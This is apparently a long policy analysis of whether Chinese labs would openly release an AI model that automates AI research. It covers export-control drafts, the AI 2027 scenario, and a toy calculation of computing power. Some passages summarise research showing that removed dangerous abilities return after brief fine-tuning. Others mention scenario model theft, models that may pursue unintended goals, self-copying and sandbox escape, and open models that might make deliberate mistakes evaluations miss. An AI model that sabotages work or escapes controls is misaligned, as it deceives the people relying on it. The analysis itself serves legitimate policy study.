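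How easily the ability comes back depends largely on when the developer removed it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for erasing dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Even the best ones failed within 16 steps of further training, where a step is one small update to the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models trained from the beginning without material related to biological weapons. Leaving out that material caused no noticeable loss of other abilities, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject, but they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

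Moonshot's cuts fall between the two. It filtered only the later stages of training, after K3 had been through its long first stage, and K3's weights are public. The biology result may also overstate how well filtering works in general. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had only about 7 billion parameters, and the filter removed facts, whereas hacking relies more on reasoning about code, which Moonshot deliberately kept. K3.1 Pro's missing ability is therefore probably easier to restore than the biological knowledge was.

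CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* notes that critics have faulted removal techniques either for weakening useful abilities or for failing to resist people who try to get around them. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that stripping out attack material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but could not eliminate the risk.

The expense of retraining gives some protection, since retraining a model as large as K3.1 Pro takes even more hardware than running it. A criminal group might not bother, particularly as V4.1 Flash scored higher on Moonshot's test and needs no retraining. Cutting back one company's model achieves little while another company publishes a stronger hacking model. A government's hackers could afford the retraining but may already have something better.

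Zhipu's warnings have an advantage over the cuts to the model's cyberattack ability, because a flaw that an organisation has repaired stays repaired whatever people later do with the weights. But the warnings help only with the flaws Zhipu found and the organisations that acted on them, and two weeks is a short time to repair old software.

### Could a company cut research ability in the same way?

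Hacking is a fairly narrow use of a broad skill, and most customers do not pay for it. Moonshot could take out the security tasks and still report that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability, because a model that understands programs well can often work out how they fail.

Research ability is much closer to what customers are buying. AI researchers and software engineers both write code, run it, read the results, find the mistake and try again. Moonshot's announcement of K3.1 Pro gives an example under the heading of coding. The model built a simulator of human walking, along with software to train and evaluate a walking controller, which is itself a small AI system. Over 167 rounds, it analyzed the results and adjusted the controller, until a simulated person who had collapsed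 within seconds could walk for 11.2 seconds. When changing the training rewards did not fix the arm movements, it investigated how the simulator behaved. Moonshot presents this as evidence of long-running coding ability, but it is also a modest piece of machine-learning research.

Companies also advertise research ability. Zhipu lists GLM-5.3's score on PostTrainBench, the test of training a small model, among its coding and office-work results, and Moonshot AI did the same for K3. A company that filtered machine-learning code, papers and experiments out of its training data would lose some of the customers who build AI products, and its model could probably still do much of the research by general reasoning. Proposals to control specific dangerous abilities instead of whole models, such as the one in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, work best when the ability can be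 separated from the model's other abilities.

A laboratory may still be able to withhold some research ability from the models it publishes. Its most valuable research knowledge includes how to keep a training run stable on thousands of chips, which experiments have already failed, and how its own code works, and few customers need any of that. The laboratory could train an internal model on its private records and publish a sister model trained without them, which would be a less useful researcher. However, a recipient with its own records could train the published model on those and be much better placed to do AI research than before.

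The cost of retraining would also offer less protection, because automated research is most valuable to organisations with thousands of chips for experiments, and those organisations could easily afford to fine-tune the model. They could even use the model to plan the work, since restoring a missing ability through further training is the kind of task that PostTrainBench measures. Zhipu's warnings have no equivalent for research. A software company can repair a flaw before hackers learn of it, but no such repair would protect people from a rival's faster progress.

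Moonshot's release principle would be easier to apply to research than its filter. The principle is met when comparable closed models have been public for at least three months, and meeting it doesn't require removing anything from the model. A Chinese company following it could publish an automated researcher some months after an American company began selling one. If the American company kept its system for internal use, the principle would set no release date, and the Chinese company would have to decide whether to be the first to make such a system public.

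## How forecast scenarios portray Chinese release decisions near AGI

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is the best known of several detailed scenarios about what might happen once AI can do AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. Millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast episode about the project's later work. In the scenario, the leading Chinese laboratory steals an automated researcher and keeps the weights private, and nobody on the Chinese side suggests publishing them.

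*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a best guess, but also as "one of many possible futures". When they published it, Eli Lifland and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be with so much detail. He thinks a specific hypothesis is useful even if it is unlikely to come true.

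### How DeepCent gets an automated researcher

The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. By early 2026, OpenBrain is using a private model, Agent-1, to make its research on algorithms 50% faster. Several rival models have caught up with its public model, Agent-0, "including an open-weights model". The story does not identify that model's developer or country. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. This is the only mention of an open-weight model in the main narrative before the story splits into two endings.

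In AI 2027, China's General Secretary begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, prompted by Communist Party hawks who warn that China can no longer ignore the race to AGI. DeepCent is then about six months behind OpenBrain's best models, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. At first the companies only have to exchange ideas. By the end of the year they are sharing model weights and dividing up work between their data centres, and the best researchers later join a collective led by DeepCent. The state sends more than 80% of new AI chips to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where the researchers will eventually live. Chinese laboratories therefore share more with one another, while the collective closes itself off from the outside world.

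The collective still falls behind, because its weaker models give its researchers less help. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic research, and decides to keep it for internal use. In February the Chinese government steals the weights. Attackers use an insider's credentials to copy the file in parts from about 25 servers in under two hours. The American president authorises cyberattacks in return, but they do little immediate damage because DeepCent has disconnected its main site from outside networks.

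By August 2027 DeepCent has trained the stolen model further and is two months behind OpenBrain. Its AI systems make algorithmic research 10 times faster, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. Chinese officials discuss stealing another set of weights and moving against Taiwan, and they approach American diplomats about arms control, but they do not discuss publishing the model they have.

In the race ending, OpenBrain presses on. By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind, and the General Secretary offers large concessions for a treaty to pause development, partly because Chinese safety experts have convinced him that AI systems may be pursuing their own goals. The Americans refuse. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain retrains its models to make them safer, and DeepCent catches up by December. American diplomats later say they could prove that China's newest model is misaligned, meaning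 it has goals its makers did not intend, if Beijing gave them access to its weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and decline. In the same ending, the American public reacts to a leak from OpenBrain, and "Activists talk about UBI [universal basic income] and open source." Congress passes a few payments for displaced workers, and the story returns to OpenBrain's private models.

### The step the story skips

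This portrayal assumes that Beijing recognises the stakes, takes control of AI development and stops Chinese companies from publishing their models. The scenario describes the first two steps in detail but never the third. In the main narrative, no official bans open releases and no company decides to end them. Readers can easily infer the third step, because a government that moves its researchers into a guarded compound is unlikely to let them publish their models. But the inference depends entirely on nationalisation. If Beijing left the companies independent, nothing in the story would explain why a company like DeepSeek stopped publishing.

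AI 2027 gives a reason for keeping weights private in its account of the American side. Before OpenBrain sells access to Agent-3-mini in July 2027, an outside evaluator fine-tunes the model on public data about biological weapons, and it becomes alarmingly good at instructing amateurs in how to make them. American officials believe that terrorists who had the weights might be able to destroy civilisation. OpenBrain had removed such data from the larger model's training, but a footnote calls it "a relatively simple matter" to train it back in. The cuts that Moonshot and Tencent made to their models' hacking skills in 2026 have the same weakness. A Chinese government that found the same danger in its own models would have good grounds for ending open release, but the scenario does not depict this.

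DeepCent's own managers hardly appear in the story. American executives, safety researchers and White House officials argue with one another, and a divided committee votes on whether to keep using a suspect model. In China, the General Secretary, the party's hawks and doves and the intelligence agencies make the choices, and in one ending the party orders DeepCent to adopt a particular safety method. The story therefore gives no role to a founder like Liang Wenfeng, who reportedly told investors that he could not hold his team together without open source.

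### Comparing the story with events

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario had put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the paper found a lead of two months at most. It also found that AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the scenario's starting estimate was too high.

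The grading covers only 2025, so it doesn't test the scenario's account of Chinese policy, which begins in mid-2026. It does affect the dates. At 65% of the original pace, the period in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. The grading puts it somewhat later still, because it projects slower growth in computing power and research staff. If Chinese politics slipped in the same proportion, the nationalisation would begin in early 2027 and the theft would take place in early 2028, so the absence of any visible sign of either by December 2026 is weak evidence against the scenario. However, there is no particular reason to expect political events in China to be delayed in proportion to progress on American benchmarks.

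Some of AI 2027's description of mid-2026 was close. It predicted that the best Chinese open-weight models would be about six months behind the best closed ones, and independent testers found a gap of four to eight months. However, AI 2027 measured the gap from OpenBrain's best models, including unreleased ones, while the testers compared public models. A footnote in AI 2027 points out that DeepSeek released R1 only a month after OpenAI released o1, but that OpenAI had probably had a comparable model for some months. By the same reasoning, the real gap in 2026 was longer than tests of public models suggest.

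The scenario may overstate China's computing power. In its August 2027, China has 10% of the world's total and American companies have 70%, so China has about 14% as much as they do. Liang's unconfirmed estimate is 5%, about a third of that. With so little computing power, a Chinese laboratory would get less out of an automated researcher than DeepCent does in the scenario.

State control has developed differently from the scenario. During 2026 Beijing reversed the sale of Manus, consulted companies about limits on their best models and proposed export licences, all of which concern technology leaving the country. It has not merged the laboratories. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba still compete for customers, and the state AI fund that invested in DeepSeek's first financing round holds a very small stake. By late 2026 Chinese laboratories had access to one another's weights, as in the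 scenario, but because they had published them openly. American companies mainly accuse Chinese developers of distillation, whereas in the scenario spies steal the whole model.

AI 2027 differs most from actual events on the publication of model weights. The scenario has Beijing begin to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, but Moonshot and Alibaba published the weights of Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 in July and August of that year. Something like this was foreseeable, since Stanford HAI traces the importance of open-weight models in China back to the scramble that followed ChatGPT, and DeepSeek had published R1's weights three months before the scenario came out. AI 2027 itself cited R1, using it to estimate how far China was behind.

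### Other scenarios and strategy papers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its assumptions about China resemble those of the later scenario. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI and make an all-out effort to catch up by building computing power faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He wanted American laboratories to guard their weights and research secrets much more closely, and he expected the American government to run some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The series describes secrets flowing from America to China. There was less reason in 2024 to consider a flow in the other direction, because Chinese laboratories had not yet published R1 or Kimi K3.

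*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, argues that a country making a bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. It also argues that states share an interest in keeping AI that could help cause mass casualties away from terrorists, much as they do with nuclear material. These arguments conflict if a Chinese laboratory considers publishing an automated researcher, because publication would reduce the fear that one country was about to gain sole control but would also make the model available to terrorists.

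In a policy paper, Anthropic describes two possible outcomes for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead in the quality, adoption and worldwide distribution of AI. In the other, the Chinese Communist Party is competitive near the frontier. Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and faster adoption in democracies. Like Kokotajlo and his colleagues, it treats the party as the competitor, so the wishes of individual Chinese companies matter little. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Chinese open ones, and would benefit commercially from the measures it recommends.

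*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, places five scenarios on a chart according to how fast AI progresses and how few developers control the most advanced systems. In the Plateau scenario, models still struggle with basic reasoning in 2026, American investment stalls and Europe builds on "open-source gains". By 2027 people are running smaller and cheaper models locally. Open models do well in this scenario because nobody is close to AGI, so no developer has to decide whether to publish an automated researcher.

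In 2026 Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which they call a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and verify that both sides comply. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, calls a joint regulatory regime the "linchpin" of the plan.

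The plan would give China by treaty some of what it steals in the earlier story. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would get access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. He thinks Washington would probably reject those terms, and that Beijing would see an agreement preserving a decisive American lead as containment. Openly releasing an automated researcher would be a serious problem for any such agreement, because the two governments would have to monitor everyone with enough chips to run it, not just each other.

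| Account | Who decides about Chinese models | What happens to open release | Why | Effect on the leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027*, race ending | The party leadership, from mid-2026 | Ends, by implication, with nationalisation | Secrecy in a race | OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent grows from two months to three |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The party leadership | As above; Beijing also refuses Americans access to weights | Distrust of American motives | OpenBrain loses its lead, then regains it with five times the computing power |
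| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | The party, in an all-out national effort | American laboratories lock down their secrets | Chinese theft | The American lead lasts only if the secrets stay safe |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy* | States | States keep the most dangerous models from terrorists | Risk of mass casualties | Rivals can sabotage a bid for sole control |
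| Centre for Future Generations, the Plateau | Not a state project near AGI | Open-source models gain ground | AI stalls before AGI | Size matters less as small local models spread |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | The American and Chinese governments, jointly | Would have to fit a joint regulatory regime | To prevent an intelligence explosion | China catches up over time |
| Events up to early December 2026 | Companies, which must register some exports | Continues for most flagships, though not Qwen4-Max | Publicity, customers and a shortage of chips | Closed models lead by roughly four to eight months |

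### Why the fictional China does not publish

Some evidence about China supports these portrayals. Beijing disciplined its technology companies harshly between 2020 and 2022, and the General Secretary in AI 2027 is similarly suspicious of software companies. Reports that officials restricted the travel of DeepSeek staff, and the draft export controls, also suggest that the government wants more say over AI. None of this shows that Beijing would merge the companies, which it did not do during the crackdown. The evidence available in April 2025 favoured continued open release, and the draft controls treat it leniently too. But that evidence comes from models that trailed the American frontier, so it was reasonable to expect Beijing to behave differently once the stakes were higher.

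More of the support for expecting Chinese developers to withhold their models comes from an analogy with American companies. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 private because it wants to use the model for its own research, and AI 2027 puts quotation marks around the "dangers" that the company cites in public. Any developer with an automated researcher, Chinese or American, would have the same incentive. Yang Zhilin's view that opening a leading model would be irrational fits this, as does Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max. But unlike OpenBrain, DeepCent is behind and short of chips. Companies in DeepCent's position have published their models to gain publicity and help from outside developers and hosts, so the American example doesn't establish what they would do.

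AI 2027's figures support a better argument for keeping a Chinese model private, which is missing from the scenario. In August 2027, American companies other than OpenBrain have half of the world's AI computing power, five times China's share, but their models are only approaching the ability that OpenBrain's had in January. If DeepCent published a model that made algorithmic research 10 times faster, those companies could run it on far more chips than DeepCent has. OpenBrain would gain little because it already has something better. Publication would therefore weaken OpenBrain's position among American companies but speed up American AI as a whole, and China could end up further behind the United States. This would give Beijing a reason to keep the model private even if it had no concerns about terrorists and no plans for nationalisation. The argument is weaker if the other American companies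 already have equally good models, as they might if the top laboratories are within two months of each other.

An open release by DeepCent would also make the story in *AI 2027* much harder to tell. Both endings lead to a bargain between an American superintelligence and a Chinese one, in which each country replaces its chips with new ones that run a jointly designed AI. The bargain works because only two powers have systems strong enough to threaten it. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, which keeps the number of contenders at two. If DeepCent had published an automated researcher a year earlier, other governments and large companies could have built powerful systems of their own, and the scenario would have had to follow dozens of actors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the Chinese part of the story by saying that China "steals the weights of the leading American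 AI, and maintains near-parity", which gives the plot the close race it needs.

Lifland's defence of detail applies here, since a story has to leave out most possibilities to be specific about any, but this one leaves out a period that matters for real release decisions. In it, the state takes over while Chinese models are still about six months behind and before any of them can automate research, so no independent Chinese company ever owns one that can. In 2026 Chinese companies remained independent and published models that were gradually getting better at research. If that continues, a company could develop a model that can automate research while it is still independent, and its managers would have to weigh losing a private advantage against the customers, reputation and staff that open release has brought them.

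## Would Beijing forbid, license or order the release of such a model?

A Chinese company that was still independent when it trained an automated AI researcher would first decide whether it wanted to publish the weights. Officials would then decide whether to allow publication, or conceivably whether to order it. Nobody has faced that choice yet, but companies made several smaller decisions of this kind in 2026, and the October draft contains most of the legal tools officials would have.

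### What has stopped releases, and what has kept them going

| Case | What stopped or changed the release | What favoured release | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nothing visible | Fame, recruitment, Chinese chips | Weights public |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Revenue (a short exclusive period) and hacking risk | Foreign customers, too few chips to serve them | Weights public, with reduced hacking ability and fees for large hosts |
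| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | Hacking risk | Foreign customers who avoid Chinese APIs | Weights public after two weeks |
| Tencent Hy4 | Hacking risk | Developers' use of its models | Filtered training data; weights promised for later |
| Alibaba Qwen4-Max | Probably revenue, possibly the draft export rules | Advertising for its cloud, which a small model can provide | Weights private; a small Qwen4 model public |
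| ByteDance Doubao | Revenue | Little, since it has customers and chips | Weights private |

Revenue is the only concern known to have kept a Chinese company's flagship model private for long. Worries about hacking have changed what was released or delayed the release. Tencent said on 4 November that it would publish Hy4's weights later, along with a report on its safety tests, according to a Reuters report carried by NewsBreak. The export rules have so far added a registration step and perhaps some caution. There is no public record of officials refusing a release, although they could refuse by phone without anyone reporting it.

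The benefits that kept releases going would not all apply to an automated researcher. Companies value foreign adoption because it brings customers, and officials value it because it brings influence. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's attempts to lead AI governance would lack traction without models that people around the world want to use. But ordinary models provide most of those customers and that influence, and Chinese chipmakers could tune their products to a model they received privately. The main reason for thinking that publication does China little harm has been that China is behind, and that would no longer be true if the model were as good as the best American ones.

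### Release without a licence, or with an automatic one

A company could publish its model freely if the model stayed outside the draft catalogue. Every flagship that Chinese companies released before 16 October 2026 is a precedent, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal report that MOFCOM has said the great majority of AI technologies would remain free to export. An automated researcher might still fall outside the catalogue if it were small, specialised and absent from public rankings. Otherwise the trend is against free release. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, several times the draft's threshold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

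It is also unclear which releases the draft would cover. Four days after the ministries published it, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, a system that helps AI models run more efficiently. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), asks whether DeepInfer would have needed a licence under the proposed rules (Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*). DeepInfer is not a model, but the draft covers methods for running top-ranked models faster, and DeepInfer speeds up a model that then ranked first for usage on the marketplace OpenRouter. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) raises the question of whether DeepSeek had official approval beforehand.

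Under the draft, a model over one of the thresholds would go through the promised automatic licensing. The nearest precedents are the registrations that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed in October and the automatic licences that China has used for imported goods since 2004. Colville notes that the goods licences usually take ten working days and that no equivalent procedure exists yet for technology. He thinks officials mainly want to monitor releases, and expects most open-source releases to continue. He also notes that MOFCOM disrupted the world's supply of rare earths in 2025 by processing ordinary export licences slowly. Delays can therefore restrict trade even when no licence is refused, but MOFCOM has never used automatic licences in this way.

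Ten working days would be very little time to assess an automated researcher. Officials would have to find out what the model could do, compare it with American systems they could not inspect, and make a decision they could not reverse. Under the routine procedure they would probably approve the model because it looked like any other large one, and if they took longer, the licence would no longer be automatic. As of 20 November, Akin still said it was unsettled which technologies were controlled and which activities companies must register.

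### A weakened or delayed model

Officials could attach conditions to a licence, or tell a company to remove an ability before publishing. As far as anyone knows, companies that have removed abilities so far have done so voluntarily. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced the cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking ability at the same time as its plan to publish the weights, so it treated the cuts as a way to keep releasing models.

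Webster gives the best reason to expect the same from the government. He thinks officials will curb open releases only when the risks they cannot otherwise reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. China's AI rules already cover training data, later training and online services, so officials can intervene at several points before resorting to a ban.

This approach suits hacking or biology better than AI research, since a company could hardly remove a model's ability to do AI research without making it bad at programming. Delaying release is more practical. Moonshot and Zhipu have waited up to two weeks, and officials might welcome a longer wait because American models would have had time to catch up before the release. But if American companies kept their best systems private, officials would not know when it was safe to release the model.

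### Use inside China only

The government could confine a model to China by putting it in the prohibited category or by refusing an ordinary licence. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that in the summer officials discussed options with companies that were as strict as barring public release. No Chinese language model is known to have been restricted in this way. The closest legal precedent is from 2020, when Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue during the dispute over TikTok, which gave it a say over any sale of the app's recommendation system. The reversal of the Manus sale is another precedent, though it concerned a company and its staff, and neither case involved stopping a free download.

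An automated researcher might fall under the ban on powerful cyber tools. In Colville's summary, the ban covers systems with high success rates at writing malicious code, evading defences, escaping from isolated test environments and copying themselves. A model that can run a research project for weeks on a computer cluster would probably be good at some of these things. The ban also has conditions about critical targets, so officials would have to interpret it broadly to stop an automated researcher. They could cite one purpose of the rules given by a MOFCOM spokesperson, to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

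However, the government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but did not. Restricting a model to domestic users would also be hard to enforce once many companies and agencies had copies that could leak. The restriction would work best if only one developer and a few state users had the model, but then most Chinese companies would gain little from it.

### Could Beijing order publication?

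Officials could use political encouragement, conditions on state money or a legal duty to press a company to publish its model, but only encouragement has a clear precedent. The State Council has urged institutions to open their models since 2025, and Alibaba's July promise to publish Qwen 3.8 may have been a response to Xi's speech. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference, quoted in The Strategist, calls an open-source ecosystem "an important path to the inclusive development of AI" but also asks governments to "respect enterprise's independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property. Alibaba withheld its next flagship four months later, ByteDance has kept its flagships closed throughout, and neither company appears to have suffered for it.

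The state has given AI companies money, but there is no public evidence that it required them to release a flagship model in return. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing support loss-making Chinese developers. A ministry could easily make publication a condition of a grant or an offer of cheap chips. If it were paying for a training run, though, it would have at least as much reason to ask for a private copy of the model. Companies that depend least on public money, such as ByteDance, could decline the offer.

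China has no law that obliges a private company to publish a model's weights. The closest powers are in patent law. The State Council can let designated organisations use an important patent owned by a state institution, and the patent office can grant compulsory licences in an emergency. But these powers apply to inventions that a patent has already described publicly, whereas weights are secret files, and most of the leading laboratories are private companies rather than state institutions. Laws on defence mobilisation and intelligence might help the state obtain a copy of a model for itself, but they would not give it an obvious way to publish the model on Hugging Face.

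Beijing could also order a release informally, and outsiders might mistake it for a voluntary one. The best argument for such an order is economic. Webster points out that cheap, capable open models challenge the American giants' high-priced business. If OpenAI or Anthropic were charging a great deal for automated research, a free Chinese model that was nearly as good would cut into the revenue that pays for American chips. But companies that are slightly behind have usually released their models anyway, so an order would seldom be necessary. Officials would need one for a company like Alibaba, which had a nearly frontier model and preferred to sell it. If the model were better than the American ones, the company would be even less willing to release it, but the state probably wouldn't want it released either.

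### An example with computing power

A simple calculation shows why the state's interest could change as Chinese models improve. Suppose China has 5 units of computing power and the United States has 100, which matches Liang's estimate of 5%. Suppose also that each country's research output is its computing power multiplied by the quality of the models it runs, and that the best American model has a quality of 1. One American company owns that model and has 20 of the 100 units. The other American companies have 80 units and models of quality 0.7, so American output is 20 × 1 + 80 × 0.7 = 76.

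Suppose that a Chinese company publishes a model, that American companies use it whenever it is better than their own, and that outside developers' improvements raise Chinese output by 10%. All these numbers are invented except the ratio of computing power.

| Quality of the Chinese model | Chinese output if private | Chinese output if published | American output if published | American lead if private | American lead if published |
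|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 76 | 25 times | 23 times |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 92 | 17 times | 19 times |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 100 | 15 times | 18 times |
| 1.2 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 120 | 13 times | 18 times |

If the Chinese model's quality is 0.6, no American company has a reason to use it for research, and China still benefits from outside help. If its quality is 1.2, American companies can run it on 20 times as much hardware as China has, which raises American output by 44, about seven times China's entire output.

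Release stops being worthwhile when the Chinese model's quality reaches about 0.8, before it has caught up with the best American model. This is because most American companies do not own the best American model and could gain from a weaker Chinese one. A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing changes little while America has stronger models. That is true of the leading American company but not necessarily of its rivals. The threshold is sensitive to the value of outside help. If outsiders raised Chinese output by 30%, release would remain worthwhile until the Chinese model was almost level with the leader.

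The example also exaggerates, because twenty times the chips would not produce twenty times the progress. Researchers run out of good ideas, and some experiments have to wait for others. The calculation treats each country as a single team, but Moonshot might care more about beating Alibaba than about the American lead. If Moonshot waited until most American companies had models as good as its own, publication would again add nothing to American output.

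American companies might refuse to use Chinese weights, but in the example, even if companies with half of the 80 units refused a Chinese model of quality 1, American output would still rise by 12, more than twice what China produced. Current use also suggests that many would accept. Airbnb uses Qwen in customer service, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese. Research is more sensitive than customer service, though. A laboratory could protect its secrets by running the model offline, but the model might still make deliberate mistakes. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that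 ordinary evaluations miss.

Third countries would gain too, and Beijing might care more about that than about how China compares with America. Companies in countries without a frontier laboratory already build on Chinese weights. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it appeared in March, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, although a Japanese government programme had helped pay for it. A published automated researcher could move such countries much closer to the frontier and make their research depend on a Chinese product. But the countries with enough chips to benefit most, such as Japan, are often American allies, which weakens this argument.

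Officials might also fail to notice that the model had crossed the threshold. They cannot test American companies' private systems, so they do not know what quality counts as 1, and none of the draft's three tests measures research ability. The company would be the first to know how much the model was speeding up its own work, and it would have a commercial reason to keep quiet about the speedup or exaggerate it. The Wire China warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, some models will get past badly drawn limits and spread around the world.

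### What American restrictions would change

Washington has so far discouraged the use of Chinese models without banning them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List in 2025, which would have required American companies to get a licence to deal with them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that as of mid-October 2026 the department had still not added laboratories to the list over distillation, though Zhipu was already on it. Officials have since discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Hindustan Times describes this as a "name and shame" campaign that would avoid new restrictions.

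Members of Congress want to go further. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). On 20 November, the chairmen of the two House committees proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and limiting the use of cybersecurity grants to buy them (Yeni Şafak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*).

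The chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to remove. They concede that models would be harder to trace, because anyone can download one, adapt it and rename it. American law is also poorly suited to restricting Chinese open models. Cheung and Wang note that an export rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models but not for published weights, and that the government withdrew the rule before it took effect. Chinese legal scholars have concluded that the United States would struggle to block the spread of Chinese open models.

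An effective American ban would give Chinese companies, Moonshot in particular, less reason to publish because they would lose customers and hosting fees. But it would also give the state less reason to stop them. If every American company obeyed a ban in the example above, even a Chinese model of quality 1.2 would leave American output at 76, and China would still benefit from developers elsewhere. The current proposals would not have this effect, since private laboratories could still use Chinese weights for their own research. A laboratory could also study a published model to learn its methods without putting it in any product.

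### What analysts expect

| Analyst | Expectation | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Singer, Carnegie Endowment, July 2026 | China will have to face the fact that some models become dangerous | Security concerns that outweigh commercial ones |
| The Strategist, published by ASPI, July 2026 | A mixture of open and closed models | A frontier model of unprecedented power |
| He, Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), summer 2026 | Open release continues "for now" | China catching up with or overtaking the United States |
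| Cheung and Wang, August 2026 | Tiers, with the most sensitive models kept in China | A model's importance to national security |
| Webster, August 2026 | Beijing has not decided; it may require specific safeguards before any ban | A serious incident or a risk that safeguards cannot reduce |
| Thorbecke, October 2026 | Beijing is not ending open release now but is showing that it could | A decision in Beijing |
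| Colville, ASPI, October 2026 | Most releases continue with little delay | Officials using licences to delay, block or steer releases |

All of them expected at least some open releases to continue in the near term. Catherine Thorbecke, a newspaper columnist, titled her piece *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*. They disagree about what would end the practice, and their views lead to different predictions for a model that could automate AI research. Webster and Scott Singer, quoted in The News International, think mainly about dangerous models, whereas He thinks about China's position relative to the United States. On the first view, a model that helped people do AI research without causing a visible accident might not alarm officials. On He's view, they would want to protect it as soon as it gave China a lead.

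Events since the summer support parts of several forecasts. Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max fits the mixture The Strategist predicted. The October draft resembles the tiers Cheung and Wang described, but it is gentler on frontier models, offering an automatic licence where the scholars had proposed a security assessment. Webster cautions about such forecasts in general, comparing the expectation of a clampdown to American scholars' decades-long habit of asking when China would become a democracy. He suggests instead studying what the government does.

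### Signs that would separate the outcomes

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the catalogue as a proposal in early December, so the catalogue's final wording may be the first useful evidence. Requiring officials to approve open releases by a fixed date would suggest routine licensing, while letting them choose the procedure freely would suggest case-by-case control.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Other possible cause |
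|---|---|---|
| MOFCOM refuses a licence for open weights, or leaves the application unanswered | Use inside China only | A dispute about training data |
| DeepSeek launches a flagship with no weights and no date for them | Use inside China only, or a long delay | Revenue before its planned listing, or its own safety rules |
| Several companies stop publishing flagships in the same month | A government instruction | A shared shortage of chips |
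| Several companies remove the same ability from their models | Weakened release as a requirement | Companies copying one another |
| MOFCOM adds research automation to the catalogue | A licence or a ban, depending on the category | None likely |
| A state grant requires the recipient to publish its flagship | Ordered release through funding | A condition that a small model would satisfy |
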